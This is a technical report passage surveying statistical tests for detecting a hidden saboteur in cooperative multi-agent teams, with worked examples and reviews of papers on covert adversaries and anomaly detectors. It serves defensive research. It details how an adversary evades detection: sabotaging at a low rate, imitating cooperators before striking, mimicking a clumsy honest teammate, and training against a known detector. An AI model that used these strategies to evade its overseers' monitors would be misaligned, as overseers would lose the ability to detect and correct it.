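Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 steps for each setting, with agents that had 2, 10 or 20 actions and followed random sequences of probabilities. The hypothesised policy was correct in half of the simulations. With N = 50, the algorithm correctly judged whether the hypothesised policy was right at close to 100% of time steps for most combinations of scores. The overlap score z₃ performed badly on its own because any two of these random policies have nearly the same action frequencies in the long run. Accuracy still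 averaged 90% with N = 10, and raising N from 50 to 100 made almost no difference.

In 78 two-player games, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy got more mixed results for agents that adapted to the other player. The algorithm usually accepted correct policies but often failed to reject wrong ones. A decision tree, for example, may differ from the hypothesis only in branches that the other player's moves never reach. Accuracy improved considerably when the other player moved at random and so explored more branches. It stayed fairly low for neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities.

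Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm recalculates its p-value at every step without correcting for earlier checks, so the p-value does not remain valid under repeated checking. In simulations, *Always Valid Inference* found that repeated looks severely inflate false positives even at a 1% threshold. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report accuracy over time steps, which doesn't show how many honest agents their algorithm wrongly rejects at least once. If it wrongly rejected every honest agent at 100 of 10,000 steps, its accuracy on honest agents would be 99%, but an observer that acted on the first rejection would have accused all of them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest replacing a hypothesis after persistent rejection and combining p-values with other evidence.

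Sethi and colleagues' main test is anytime-valid and needs no specific alternative. It counts how often each state follows each other state, and measures how far these frequencies are from the closest ones the cooperative hypothesis allows. Because the observed frequencies always fit the data better than a policy chosen in advance, the test raises its threshold to compensate. An observer that treats "helped" and "harmed" as the two states needs roughly 150 actions to accuse the mild saboteur among four suspects, compared with at most 64 when it knows the saboteur's policy. The threshold rises quickly with the number of states. With 20 states, it is at least 380 nats above the usual log(1/α), so on all but the smallest grids an observer would do better to list some plausible adversaries and bet on those.

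## Adversaries who limit the evidence they give

The saboteurs in the examples so far ignore the observer. An adversary that expects a test can choose how much evidence to give away. The simplest way is to follow its harmful policy for a fraction ε of the time (the sabotage rate) and imitate a cooperative teammate the rest of the time.

In the running example, a cooperator does harm by mistake 20% of the time, and a fully opposed teammate does harm 80% of the time. An adversary with sabotage rate ε therefore does harm with probability 0.2 + 0.6ε. At ε = 1/3 this is 40%, so the mild saboteur behaves like a fully opposed teammate that imitates a cooperator in two out of three actions.

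### Why evidence falls with the square of the sabotage rate

Let r be the likelihood ratio of an action under full opposition, which is 4 for a harmful action and 1/4 for a helpful one. When the adversary mixes the two policies, the ratio becomes 1 + ε(r − 1). A harmful action multiplies the odds by 1 + 3ε, and a helpful one by 1 − 0.75ε.

As with small differences in value, the evidence rate falls with the square, because the step for each harmful action and the adversary's excess of harmful actions both shrink roughly in proportion to ε. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

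D(ε) ≈ ½ε²χ², where χ² = Σ [π1(a) − π0(a)]² / π0(a), summed over the actions a

Here π1 is the fully opposed policy. In the example, χ² is 0.36/0.2 + 0.36/0.8 = 2.25, so the evidence rate is about 1.125ε² nats per action. At this rate, reaching the required 4.18 nats takes about 3.7/ε² actions. Each of the adversary's actions does 0.6ε more harm than a cooperator's would, so the total extra harm before an accusation is about 2.2/ε.

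| Sabotage rate ε | Harmful actions | Evidence rate | Actions before a verdict | Extra harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.83 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 40% | 0.105 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.0105 | 400 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 20.6% | 0.00011 | 37,000 | 224 |

The first row uses the exact delay, and the others use Wald's approximation with error rates of 1% and 5%. Cutting the sabotage rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the adversary's average harm per action to a tenth, but it goes undetected almost a hundred times as long, so it does nearly ten times as much harm in total. With unlimited time, an adversary can therefore do as much harm as it likes by sabotaging rarely enough.

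### What a time limit does

In most games the suspect takes a limited number of actions, T, so an adversary gains nothing by stretching the expected detection delay beyond T. Its best choice is the sabotage rate that makes the expected delay about equal to T, which is ε ≈ 1.9/√T. The extra harm is then at most about 1.16√T, so a game four times as long allows only twice as much extra harm.

The limit is about 12 extra harmful actions in a game of 100 actions and about 116 in a game of 10,000. An adversary can do more total harm in the longer game, but only at a much lower rate of just over one extra harmful action per hundred.

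An adversary that must never raise suspicion can do far less harm. Suppose it wants the two error rates of any possible test to add up to at least 90%, so that no observer can do much better than random guessing, which gives 100%. By Pinsker's inequality, it can ensure this by keeping the total expected evidence over the whole game to 0.02 nats, which allows about eight extra harmful actions in 10,000. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025), a paper on attacks against control systems, justifies the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a measure of stealth partly by inequalities that hold over any finite period. It warns, however, that the measure may be a poor one when the period is short.

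The same square root appears in covert communication, where a sender tries to hide that it is transmitting. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states that the sender can hide on the order of √n bits in n uses of a channel. To reach that rate, the sender needs to know a lower limit on the eavesdropper's noise. Similarly, a saboteur needs to know how often honest teammates make mistakes.

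When the observer has no deadline, an adversary can imitate a cooperator for a while before it starts sabotaging. Fifty cooperative actions lower the sum for the mild saboteur by about 4.6 nats, which doubles the evidence the observer later needs. Tests for a change in behaviour, such as the CUSUM procedure, avoid this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it goes negative. But after each reset, a cooperative teammate's sum can again reach the threshold by chance, so a false alarm is certain eventually. The designer can only choose the average time between false alarms, γ.

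The average time to a false alarm, γ, limits the harm much as a deadline does. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), damage is the size of the adversary's effect multiplied by the time before detection, and it can be at most of order √γ. The adversary achieves this order with an effect of size 1/√γ, which takes about 0.56γ to detect. A much smaller effect lasts for about γ, when a false alarm would have happened anyway, so shrinking the effect further gains little time. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) likewise finds that total damage is of the largest order when γ times the divergence stays constant.

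### When the observer tests for the wrong amount of sabotage

These delays are for an observer who tests for the sabotage rate the adversary actually uses. Suppose the observer instead tests for the mild saboteur, who does harm 40% of the time. A harmful action then adds 0.69 nats to the sum and a helpful one subtracts 0.29, so the sum rises on average only if the suspect does harm more than 29% of the time. If the adversary does harm 26% of the time, its sum tends to fall. The observer clears this adversary about 85% of the time, typically within about 60 actions, and the adversary can then act freely.

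A safer plan is to test for the mildest sabotage that matters and clear nobody before the game ends. In a game of 400 actions, suppose the observer tests for a harm rate of 26% and accuses when the likelihood ratio reaches 100. Each harmful action adds 0.262 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, and each helpful one subtracts 0.078. A suspect can then do harm at most 105 times without crossing the threshold. An honest teammate makes 80 mistakes on average, so an adversary can do only about 25 more harmful things than that without being accused. This limit holds even if the adversary can see the log-likelihood ratio and does harm only when it is low.

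This test responds more slowly to open sabotage. A fully opposed adversary goes undetected for about 24 actions and takes about 14 extra harmful actions, compared with four under a test designed for it. The observer can avoid most of this delay by splitting its initial stake between mild and full sabotage, as it can with any list of candidate policies.

### Hiding behind honest mistakes

The ε² law depends on honest teammates sometimes taking the harmful action. If no honest teammate would ever pull the lever that jams the loading door, the first pull proves that the suspect is adversarial. An adversary can postpone the pull by lowering ε, but it gets only one, so restraint no longer increases the total harm.

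An action that honest teammates rarely take is almost as revealing. If they pull the lever by mistake once in 1,000 actions and an adversary does so 6.1% of the time, each pull adds 4.1 nats of evidence, and two pulls are usually enough for an accusation. In the running example, an adversary that also takes six extra harmful actions in every hundred takes about 24 before the observer accuses it.

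The noisily rational policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so in that model the ε² law always applies once ε is small enough. In practice, how much harm an adversary can hide depends on how often honest teammates make mistakes. If honest teammates do harm with probability e, the limit on extra harmful actions in a game of T actions is about √(8.4e(1 − e)T). In a 400-action game, reducing honest mistakes from 20% to 5% lowers this limit from 23 to about 13. Training teammates to make fewer mistakes therefore also makes sabotage easier to detect.

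With more than two actions available, an adversary can do better than switch between its harmful policy and imitation. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) derives the attack that lowers a victim's average payoff the most for a given divergence from normal play. This attack multiplies the normal probability of each outcome by exp(−θu), where u is the victim's payoff and θ sets the strength of the attack, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

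When a noisily rational cooperator makes a single decision, it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(κQ0). This formula multiplies that by exp(−θQ0), giving exp((κ − θ)Q0), which is the policy of a cooperator with a lower κ. The most efficient saboteur therefore acts exactly like a slightly clumsier honest teammate, and no number of observations can distinguish them. An observer that tolerates clumsy teammates down to some value of κ also tolerates any saboteur whose κ − θ stays above that value.

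In the corridor, where the suspect can load a box, wait or block a teammate, such a saboteur loads less often and waits and blocks more often, by about equal amounts. When the sabotage is slight, this harms the team about 16% more than occasionally following the fully adversarial policy would at the same evidence rate. Waiting provided no evidence in a test for full opposition, but an observer looking for this saboteur should count it as slightly suspicious.

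### Games between an observer and a deceiver

In most mathematical work on deception and sequential testing, the two sides are opponents who share no task. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) describes a blue team that must keep its velocity near a target while misleading a red team that watches its position. Blue assumes that red runs an SPRT between "no misdirection" and a particular pattern of misdirection. Blue minimises the cost of its own task minus λ times the expected log-likelihood ratio. Unlike a saboteur trying to look honest, blue therefore wants to raise the ratio, so that red sees the decoy pattern.

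In the paper's simulations, as λ increased in three equal steps, the expected log-likelihood ratio rose by about 10, 19 and 27 nats, and the cost of blue's own task rose by 0.11, 0.45 and 0.99 from a starting value of 0.33. Doubling the shift in evidence thus roughly quadrupled the increase in task cost. At the highest of these λ values, the expected ratio still favoured "no misdirection" by about 70 nats.

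In this Stackelberg game, red moves first and blue responds. Red has agents who can find out blue's strategy and secretly change the decoy pattern. Red would like to remove all misdirection, but blue would probably not accept that, so the model penalises red for large changes. In one set of experiments, the expected log-likelihood ratio was 23.2 without any change and between 0.04 and 5 with red's changes, depending on the penalty. These results require linear motion, quadratic costs and an observer who can tamper with the other side's plans, which are demanding conditions for someone watching a teammate.

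Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, keep the red and blue teams but ask how much deception can escape detection. Red now sees blue's whole state, knows the deceptive pattern and tests for it with error rates of 1%. In a 20-step task, deception at an intensity of 0.04 (on a scale that runs to 0.5) kept the probability of detection below 2% at each step. That limit would in principle allow a 40% chance of detection over the 20 steps, but almost none of the 500 simulated runs crossed the detection threshold. In a sample run, red detected the deception at intensities of 0.2 and above.

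Blue stays hidden partly because red tests for the full deceptive pattern, while blue follows a weaker version of it. By the paper's formula for the expected log-likelihood ratio, red's sum falls on average when blue's deviation has the same shape as the tested pattern but less than half its strength. Red makes the same mistake as the observer who tests for 40% harm when the truth is 26%. Blue would find it harder to fool an observer that tested for weaker deception.

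### When a sequential ratio test is part of an equilibrium

An observer would like a test that still works after the adversary adapts to it. *Adversarially robust sequential hypothesis testing* (Cao, Zhang and Zou, 2022) studies a game in which the adversary chooses the distribution of the observations under each hypothesis from a permitted set, and incurs a penalty that depends on its choice. In a team, this penalty could represent the sabotage an adversary gives up when it imitates a cooperator.

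Cao and colleagues prove that an SPRT between a chosen pair of distributions is part of a Nash equilibrium as both error rates approach zero, under these main conditions:

- No other permitted pair gives the adversary a better payoff against this test, after costs.
- Every permitted distribution under the cooperative hypothesis makes the test's sum fall on average.
- Every permitted distribution under the adversarial hypothesis makes it rise on average.

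The observations must also be independent draws from the distributions the adversary picks. A test for a 40% harm rate fails the last condition if the adversary may choose 26%, but a test for 26% meets it if the adversary must do harm at least that often.

*Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2022) replaces the costs with a limit on how far the adversary may distort each distribution. The game is zero-sum and allows any number of hypotheses. At equilibrium, the adversary picks the distortion that minimizes the divergence between its distribution and a rival hypothesis, and the delay approaches log(1/α) divided by that minimum. The observer compares the observed frequencies with every distribution the adversary could have produced under the other hypotheses.

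Neither paper lets the adversary change its approach during the test. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025), the adversary sees all past observations and picks a new distribution before each new observation. A modified SPRT, which tracks two likelihood ratios, still achieves the best possible trade-off between delay and errors as the error probabilities approach zero. The closest pair of permitted distributions again determines how quickly the test reaches a verdict. Whatever the adversary picks, the average step towards the correct verdict is at least as large as it would be for that pair, so adapting doesn't help the adversary in the long run.

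All of these results require a gap between the behavior allowed to a cooperator and that allowed to an adversary. Modak and colleagues assume that the two sets of distributions do not overlap, and Pan and colleagues keep the permitted distortion small enough to guarantee a gap. A saboteur who can imitate a cooperator perfectly removes the gap, and the observer can restore it only by choosing how much sabotage to ignore. A time limit provides a basis for choosing that amount, because very mild sabotage does little harm before the game ends.

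Kazari and colleagues meet the same difficulty. They note that an attacker might do best by causing an infinitesimal loss per round and delaying detection forever, so they require a minimum average loss. As the penalty for false alarms grows, the attacker's best guaranteed result comes from causing exactly that minimum. Their adversary is an outsider who tampers with the recommendations that coordinate a group of players, such as the routes suggested by a map service. The detector's guarantee covers only the family of attacks described above, and an attacker who knows the detector may do more harm with an attack outside that family.

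*Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (Li, Mo and Hao, 2019) contains the model closest to a team with a hidden traitor. A group of s sensors observes the same yes-or-no fact, and an adversary controls c of them. The observer knows c but not which sensors are compromised. Because even one compromised sensor could report anything, adding up all the evidence would be unsafe. Li and colleagues run a separate test on each sensor and stop when s − c of the tests have crossed the same threshold.

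The adversary's best reply is to make its sensors report as if the opposite fact were true. If c of the s sensors are traitors, the team at equilibrium gathers evidence as fast as s − 2c honest sensors would, because each traitor withholds its own evidence and cancels that of one honest sensor. With two traitors among ten sensors, the decision takes about 1.7 times as long as with ten honest sensors. The vote protects the team's decision without identifying the traitors, so it suits an observer who mainly wants to limit their influence.

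Insiders also appear in control theory. In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025), the adversary is the actuator, the component that carries out the controller's commands, and it balances harm against the chance of detection. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) covers an attacker who alters commands on their way to the system. It defines an attack as ε-stealthy if the average divergence per step is at most ε. This ε therefore limits the evidence rate, and it corresponds roughly to the square of the sabotage rate in this report.

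### Whether the threat of detection is enough

The same mathematics is also encouraging for a defender, because an adversary that wants to avoid detection has to behave well most of the time, and good behaviour helps the team. Without an observer, an open saboteur would take 6,000 extra harmful actions in every 10,000. A test limits an adversary that avoids detection to about 116, a cut of 98%, and the observer may never need to accuse anyone. An adversary that doesn't care about detection does even less harm, because the observer can remove it after about four extra harmful actions. In tests on a standard traffic-routing problem, Kazari and colleagues likewise report that their detector effectively limits the victim's loss.

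The argument works best in long games. In a game of 100 actions, the test lowers the maximum number of extra harmful actions from 60 to about 12. The argument also assumes that harm comes in many small pieces. The test protects a task only if ruining it takes more extra harmful actions than the limit allows, so a limit of 12 doesn't protect a 100-action task that a saboteur can ruin with three well-chosen actions.

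When a single act can do the damage, the test offers almost no protection. An adversary can imitate a cooperator for 99 actions and pull the lever on the 100th. Until then, its actions have the same probabilities as a cooperator's, so no test can tell them apart. The pull may prove that it is an adversary, but by then the door is jammed. Even an adversary that doesn't wait, with a sabotage rate of 0.1, takes its first extra harmful action after about 17 actions on average, while an accusation takes about 400.

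The defender then needs a way to observe an attempt without letting it cause harm. Suppose a second teammate must approve every pull of the lever and blocks 95% of the wrongful ones. If honest teammates never try to pull it, the first attempt still proves guilt, and 95% of the time the observer gets that proof while the door still works.

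## Simulated teams with a hidden adversary

In a simulation, researchers know which agent is the adversary and how often it sabotages, so they can compare a test's verdicts and delays with the truth. Gauthier and colleagues used two small games to check whether the delay grows as 1/ε² when the sabotage rate ε shrinks, as their limit on the expected delay implies.

### A timid attacker in grid soccer

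An attacker has the ball and tries to reach the far side of a 5×4 grid. A defender, whose moves sometimes fail, tries to take the ball away. Gauthier and colleagues computed the equilibrium policies of both players and used the attacker's policy as the cooperative hypothesis.

The alternative is a timid attacker, which in every state cuts the probability of moving towards the goal by 90% and splits the removed probability equally between retreating and waiting. The suspect follows this policy a fraction ε of the time and plays the equilibrium the rest of the time. The observer knows ε and accuses the suspect when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, which limits false accusations to 5%. Gauthier and colleagues ran 150 trials for each of five values of ε, from 0.05 to 0.5.

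The researchers first had to adjust the equilibrium policy. It often gives poor moves a probability of exactly zero, so a single retreat could have proved the deviation. They mixed in 5% random play, which gives each of the five actions at least a 1% chance. The slow detection in the experiment therefore depends on honest mistakes that they added.

When the way to the goal is clear, the adjusted equilibrium attacker moves forward 96% of the time and takes each other action 1% of the time. A suspect with ε = 0.5 retreats 22.6% of the time and waits just as often. Either action therefore has a likelihood ratio of 22.6, which is high enough for an accusation on the first move.

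Gauthier and colleagues show their average delays only on a graph, but the delay for this one state can be estimated from the probabilities they print. The estimates in the table are log 20, or 3.0 nats, divided by the evidence rate, ignoring overshoot. The last column extrapolates from the delay at ε = 0.5 to the other rows using the 1/ε² law.

| ε | Evidence rate | Estimated actions | Actions under the 1/ε² law |
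|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.031 | 98 | 274 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 31 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Gauthier and colleagues report that the measured delays follow the 1/ε² curve exactly. In this state, however, the curve overstates the delay at ε = 0.05 almost threefold. The approximation behind it holds only when likelihood ratios are close to 1, and even at ε = 0.05 a retreat is 3.2 times as likely under the alternative. The full game also has states in which the defender blocks the way and the attacker rarely moves forward anyway, so delays averaged over the whole game may follow a different curve.

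The match also doesn't show that the theory predicts the absolute delays, because Gauthier and colleagues drew the theoretical curve through the measured delay at ε = 0.5. The comparison tests only how fast the delay grows as ε falls.

The slower detections would take many games. In a sample game, the equilibrium attacker scored after five moves. At that pace, 98 actions would take about 20 games, and the observer would have to carry its sum from one game to the next.

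### A predator with an unknown sabotage rate

The other game has three predators and one prey on a 10×10 grid. Under the cooperative hypothesis, a predator picks uniformly at random among its five actions. The suspect mixes this with hunting, at a rate ε between 0.05 and 0.8. When hunting, it gives a step towards the prey ten times the weight of a neutral action, and a neutral action ten times the weight of a step away.

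This time the observer doesn't know ε. It averages the likelihood ratios for five candidate rates, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and accuses when the average reaches 20.

In a sample run with ε = 0.6, the average ratio rose from 1 to 30 in eight actions, as the suspect mostly stepped towards the prey. Then the suspect stepped away and waited, and the ratio fell to 4.5. An observer who checked the ratio only after ten actions would have kept watching. By Ville's inequality, an accusation after the eighth action still stays within the 5% limit.

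The square law should work better here than in soccer, because no action is rare under the cooperative hypothesis and so no single action is strong evidence. When the prey lies diagonally from the suspect, the printed policies give an evidence rate of 0.0061 nats per action at ε = 0.1 and 0.054 at ε = 0.3. Tripling ε therefore multiplies the rate by 8.9, close to the predicted nine. An observer who knew ε would need about 490 actions at ε = 0.1 and 55 at ε = 0.3. An observer who did not know ε, and counted only the fifth of its stake placed on the right candidate, would need about 750 and 85.

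Gauthier and colleagues report that the delays follow 1/ε² in this game too. The lowest rate they tested, 0.05, is a hard case for this observer, though, because its lowest candidate is 0.1. For small rates, a bet on rate b against a suspect whose true rate is ε grows by about

χ²(bε − b²/2)

nats per action, where χ² measures how different the two policies are, as before. This is zero when b is twice ε. With the prey on the diagonal, the exact growth is 0.00003 nats per action, compared with 0.0015 for a bet on the true rate. An accusation then depends almost entirely on lucky fluctuations, and the 5,000-step limit on each game cuts off the longest delays. Adding 0.05 to the list would solve the problem for at most 0.2 nats of extra evidence at the other rates.

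Both of these experiments measured delay. To measure false alarms, Gauthier and colleagues simulated a two-player repeated game at equilibrium and applied their test of payoffs, with 300 runs in each of 12 settings. The false alarm rate stayed below its limit in all 12. With a limit of 5%, the most cautious bets produced no false alarms, and the boldest produced them in 3% of runs.

### Searching for an impostor with a game tree

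Gauthier and colleagues' observer only watches, but the observer in do Carmo Alves and colleagues' box-collecting game is also a member of the team. It has to choose its own actions while working out which teammate is the impostor. Their method, Bayesian Adversary Estimation (BAE), uses a single search to do both.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates each action's value by simulating many possible futures and averaging the rewards. BAE's tree alternates between the observer's moves, where the search favours actions with high average rewards, and the impostor's moves, where it favours those with low averages. It also favours rarely tried actions, so that one unlucky simulation doesn't rule out a good move.

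The observer doesn't know which teammate is the impostor, so before each simulation it picks one at random to play that role, with probability proportional to its current suspicion of each. When the search ends, the observer takes its own best action. It then reads the Q-values at the impostor's next move, which estimate how much each action would be worth to the team if an impostor took it.

BAE converts these into likelihoods by the rough rule described earlier, one minus the action's share of the total Q-value. In the paper's example, the observer has three teammates and suspects each with probability 1/3. Two go left, which has a likelihood of 0.265, and the third goes right, which has a likelihood of 0.735. The update lowers the observer's suspicion of the first two to 0.21 each and raises its suspicion of the third to 0.58. (The paper has 0.57, because it rounds along the way.)

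The rule works less well with more actions. Suppose a teammate has six actions, one worth twice as much to the team as each of the others. The shares are then 2/7 and 1/7, and the likelihoods 5/7 and 6/7. A teammate that takes a poor action becomes only 1.2 times as suspect as one that takes the best action, a difference of 0.18 nats. It would take 25 such differences in a row to reach the 4.55 nats needed for an accusation in the standard example. A noisily rational model with a high κ would separate the two actions much faster.

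### How well it found the impostor

Do Carmo Alves and colleagues tested BAE in four scenarios, with 50 runs of each. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true impostor. The observer is one of the agents, so a team of three has two suspects and a team of five has four.

| Scenario | Chance | BAE | AGA | ABU | OEATA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid, 3 agents, 1 box | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
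| 9×9 grid, 3 agents, 5 boxes | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| As above, with 5 agents | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 5 agents, most boxes need cooperation | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

AGA and ABU compare each teammate's behaviour with a list of template policies, using gradient ascent and Bayesian updating respectively. Do Carmo Alves and colleagues trained an impostor template over 200 games and added it to the list. But the honest templates were not the policies that the honest teammates followed, so the poor results of AGA and ABU may be due as much to the templates as to the methods.

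OEATA-A, the earlier method of Shafipour and Fallah, updates its estimates only when a teammate completes a task. This impostor never completes one, so the method's estimates about it stayed at their initial values.

BAE has the highest average in every row, but its lead in the 9×9 game with three agents was not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.23). In the same game with five agents, its lead over AGA was significant only at a 6% threshold, while the paper uses 1% elsewhere. BAE's planning time was similar to AGA's and ABU's except in the cooperative scenario, where it took about 14 seconds per decision and they took 10 or 11. OEATA-A took about 75 seconds.

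Even BAE's best result is far from enough for an accusation. Starting from even odds, reaching a probability of 0.76 takes only 1.15 nats of evidence. In the cooperative scenario, the rise from 0.25 to 0.31 takes 0.3 nats.

An average probability also doesn't show how individual runs turned out. BAE could average 0.76 by assigning the true adversary a probability of about 0.76 in every run, or by identifying the adversary with certainty in 38 runs and wrongly identifying an honest teammate with certainty in the other 12. An observer that accused a teammate only when nearly certain would accuse nobody in the first case, but would remove an honest teammate in almost a quarter of games in the second.

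In these results, the observer knew how its honest teammates behaved. In other tests, do Carmo Alves and colleagues combined BAE with AGA or ABU, so that the observer had to learn this during the game. The observer then assigned the impostor an average probability of 0.56 to 0.58 with two suspects, and 0.27 to 0.30 with four. Not knowing how honest teammates behave removed most of BAE's advantage over chance in the smallest game, and about half or more of it in the game with five agents and individual tasks.

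### What the update leaves out

BAE assumes that the team has exactly one impostor, so the probabilities it assigns to each agent being the impostor always add up to one. Even if every agent were honest, one would always be the leading suspect. Because every scenario in the experiments contained an impostor, the results don't show how often BAE would mistake an honest agent for an impostor in a team that has none.

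The update also omits π0(a), the probability that an honest teammate would take the same action. This omission is correct if honest teammates choose uniformly at random, because π0(a) is then the same for every action and cancels when the observer rescales.

Real teammates do not act at random, so the error can lead the observer to suspect the wrong agent. Suppose that in some state an honest teammate waits 60% of the time and blocks a path 2% of the time, while an impostor waits 50% of the time and blocks 30% of the time. If one suspect waits and the other blocks, an update that ignores π0 gives the suspect that waited a 62% chance of being the impostor, when the correct figure is 5%.

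Do Carmo Alves and colleagues criticise OEATA-A for a related mistake. It judges teammates by the tasks they complete, so it often classifies idle or weak agents as adversaries even when they mean to help. The same criticism applies to BAE. Waiting is usually worth less to the team than loading a box, so an honest teammate that is too weak to lift anything looks suspicious each time it waits. The observer could avoid this with little extra computation, because it already simulates its honest teammates in the search and could use the same simulations to estimate how often they would wait.

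With an honest model, the observer could also allow for the possibility that there is no impostor. Suppose it gives this a prior of 50% and divides the rest equally among four suspects. If three of them look innocent, the fourth's likelihood ratio must reach 76, or 4.3 nats, before the observer is 95% sure that the fourth is the impostor. Accusing at that threshold would turn BAE's suspicions into a test with a stopping rule. BAE currently produces a probability for each teammate, but no threshold for accusing one and no error rate.

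Do Carmo Alves and colleagues also found that BAE is slow when few actions distinguish an impostor from an honest teammate. They tried giving each suspect its own search tree to keep the values for different suspects separate, but saw no significant improvement. This fits the theory of goal-ambiguous actions, which give the observer no evidence however carefully it calculates.

### Detectors that model only normal play

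An alternative is to model honest behaviour closely without modelling the adversary. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) did this in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for teams in which an attacker takes control of one agent. Each agent has a neural network that predicts its teammates' next actions from what the agent can see. The networks learn from 20,000 games of normal play.

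Each action then gets a score,

z = log[p(action taken) / p(most likely action)]

which is zero for the expected action and negative for any other. An agent raises an alarm when a teammate's average score falls below a threshold, and a single alarm from any agent counts as a detection. No adversarial policy appears in the formula, so the score is a measure of surprise and not a likelihood ratio.

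In the running example, a helpful action scores 0 and a harmful one scores −1.39. A cooperator averages −0.28, a mild saboteur −0.55 and a fully opposed teammate −1.11. But these averages depend on which states the teammate encounters. In a state where all actions are equally likely, every action scores 0. A mild saboteur that spends half its time in such states averages −0.28, the same as a cooperator that never encounters them.

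Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two battles from the video game StarCraft II, a chase game in which three agents hunt a prey, and a foraging game on an 8×8 grid. In one attack, the adversary had learned to choose the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward. In another, the adversary altered the victim's observations to make it act harmfully. They evaluated 400 games for each attack.

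They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked game looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Attack | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Chase | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Altered observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

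In the larger StarCraft battle, where games can last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false alarm rate close to zero. The agents have more than ten actions to choose from and almost never take some of them, so the detector can quickly identify an attacker that takes one of these rare actions.

Detection took a larger share of the game in the chase, which lasts 25 steps. The hunters have only five actions, and in the opening steps the detector assigns them almost equal probabilities, so the first few scores are close to zero whether or not an attack is under way.

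Kazari and colleagues also used knowledge of the detector to train attackers, rewarding them for both harming the team and looking normal. In three of the games, the better an attacker hid, the less harm it did, as the theory predicts. But in foraging, one attack did as much harm as the open attack, and the detector flagged it only about 20% of the time.

Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons for such failures. The agents may see such different parts of the game that they can't predict one another well, or the task may need such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour makes the team fail.

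### A score with a fixed average

The detector's dependence on the situation has a neat solution when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, predict each action as a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The same score then becomes

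z = −½(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

which is minus half the squared distance between the action and the prediction, measured in units of the expected spread. If the prediction is correct, z has mean −d/2 and variance d/2, where d is the number of dimensions of the action. These values are the same in every state. A teammate in an unpredictable situation has a wide Σ, so larger departures from μ count for less.

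Because the average score is constant, the observer can use CUSUM, the procedure that resets its sum to zero whenever it goes negative. For a robot with four-dimensional actions, the score averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1.41. If the dimensions are independent and the robot acts two standard deviations away from the prediction in each one, the score is −8, which is 4.2 standard deviations below average. CUSUM subtracts a small allowance, here 0.5, and adds the remaining 3.7 to the sum. A second sum tracks scores that are too high, so a teammate that follows the prediction too exactly also looks suspicious.

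Kazari and colleagues say that existing sequential tests don't apply directly because the distribution of actions changes with the state. Gauthier and colleagues handle this by computing the likelihood ratio separately in each state, and their guarantee still holds. The harder problem is that computing the ratio also requires an adversarial policy, which Kazari and colleagues chose not to assume.

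The detector was tested on four games from the public collection PettingZoo, with 500 games per attack. One attacker minimised the team's reward, one acted at random, and one shifted the victim's normal actions slightly in a harmful direction. Two others, A and B, used knowledge of the detector to try to keep the score near its average. Each table cell gives the AUC, followed by the reward the team lost as a percentage of its loss to the open attack.

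| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise reward | 0.996 (100%) | 0.993 (100%) | 0.995 (100%) | 0.999 (100%) |
| Random actions | 0.995 (66%) | 0.843 (91%) | 0.677 (66%) | 0.997 (18%) |
| Small shifts | 0.674 (32%) | 0.653 (31%) | 0.884 (27%) | 0.581 (9%) |
| Detector-aware, A | 0.929 (89%) | 0.988 (99%) | 0.992 (90%) | 0.907 (91%) |
| Detector-aware, B | 0.954 (81%) | 0.968 (88%) | 0.912 (69%) | 0.876 (61%) |

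Kazari and colleagues' detector was nearly perfect against the most harmful attack in every game, but it was much less accurate against some weaker attacks. In World Comm, random actions did two-thirds as much harm as the open attack, yet the AUC was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, small shifts did about a third as much harm, with an AUC of 0.674. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection.

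The covariance matrix was essential. When Kazari and colleagues treated the dimensions of an action as independent, the AUC against random actions in Tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53, little better than guessing. The dimensions of an honest agent's actions vary together in regular patterns, and a random action is detectable mainly because it breaks those patterns.

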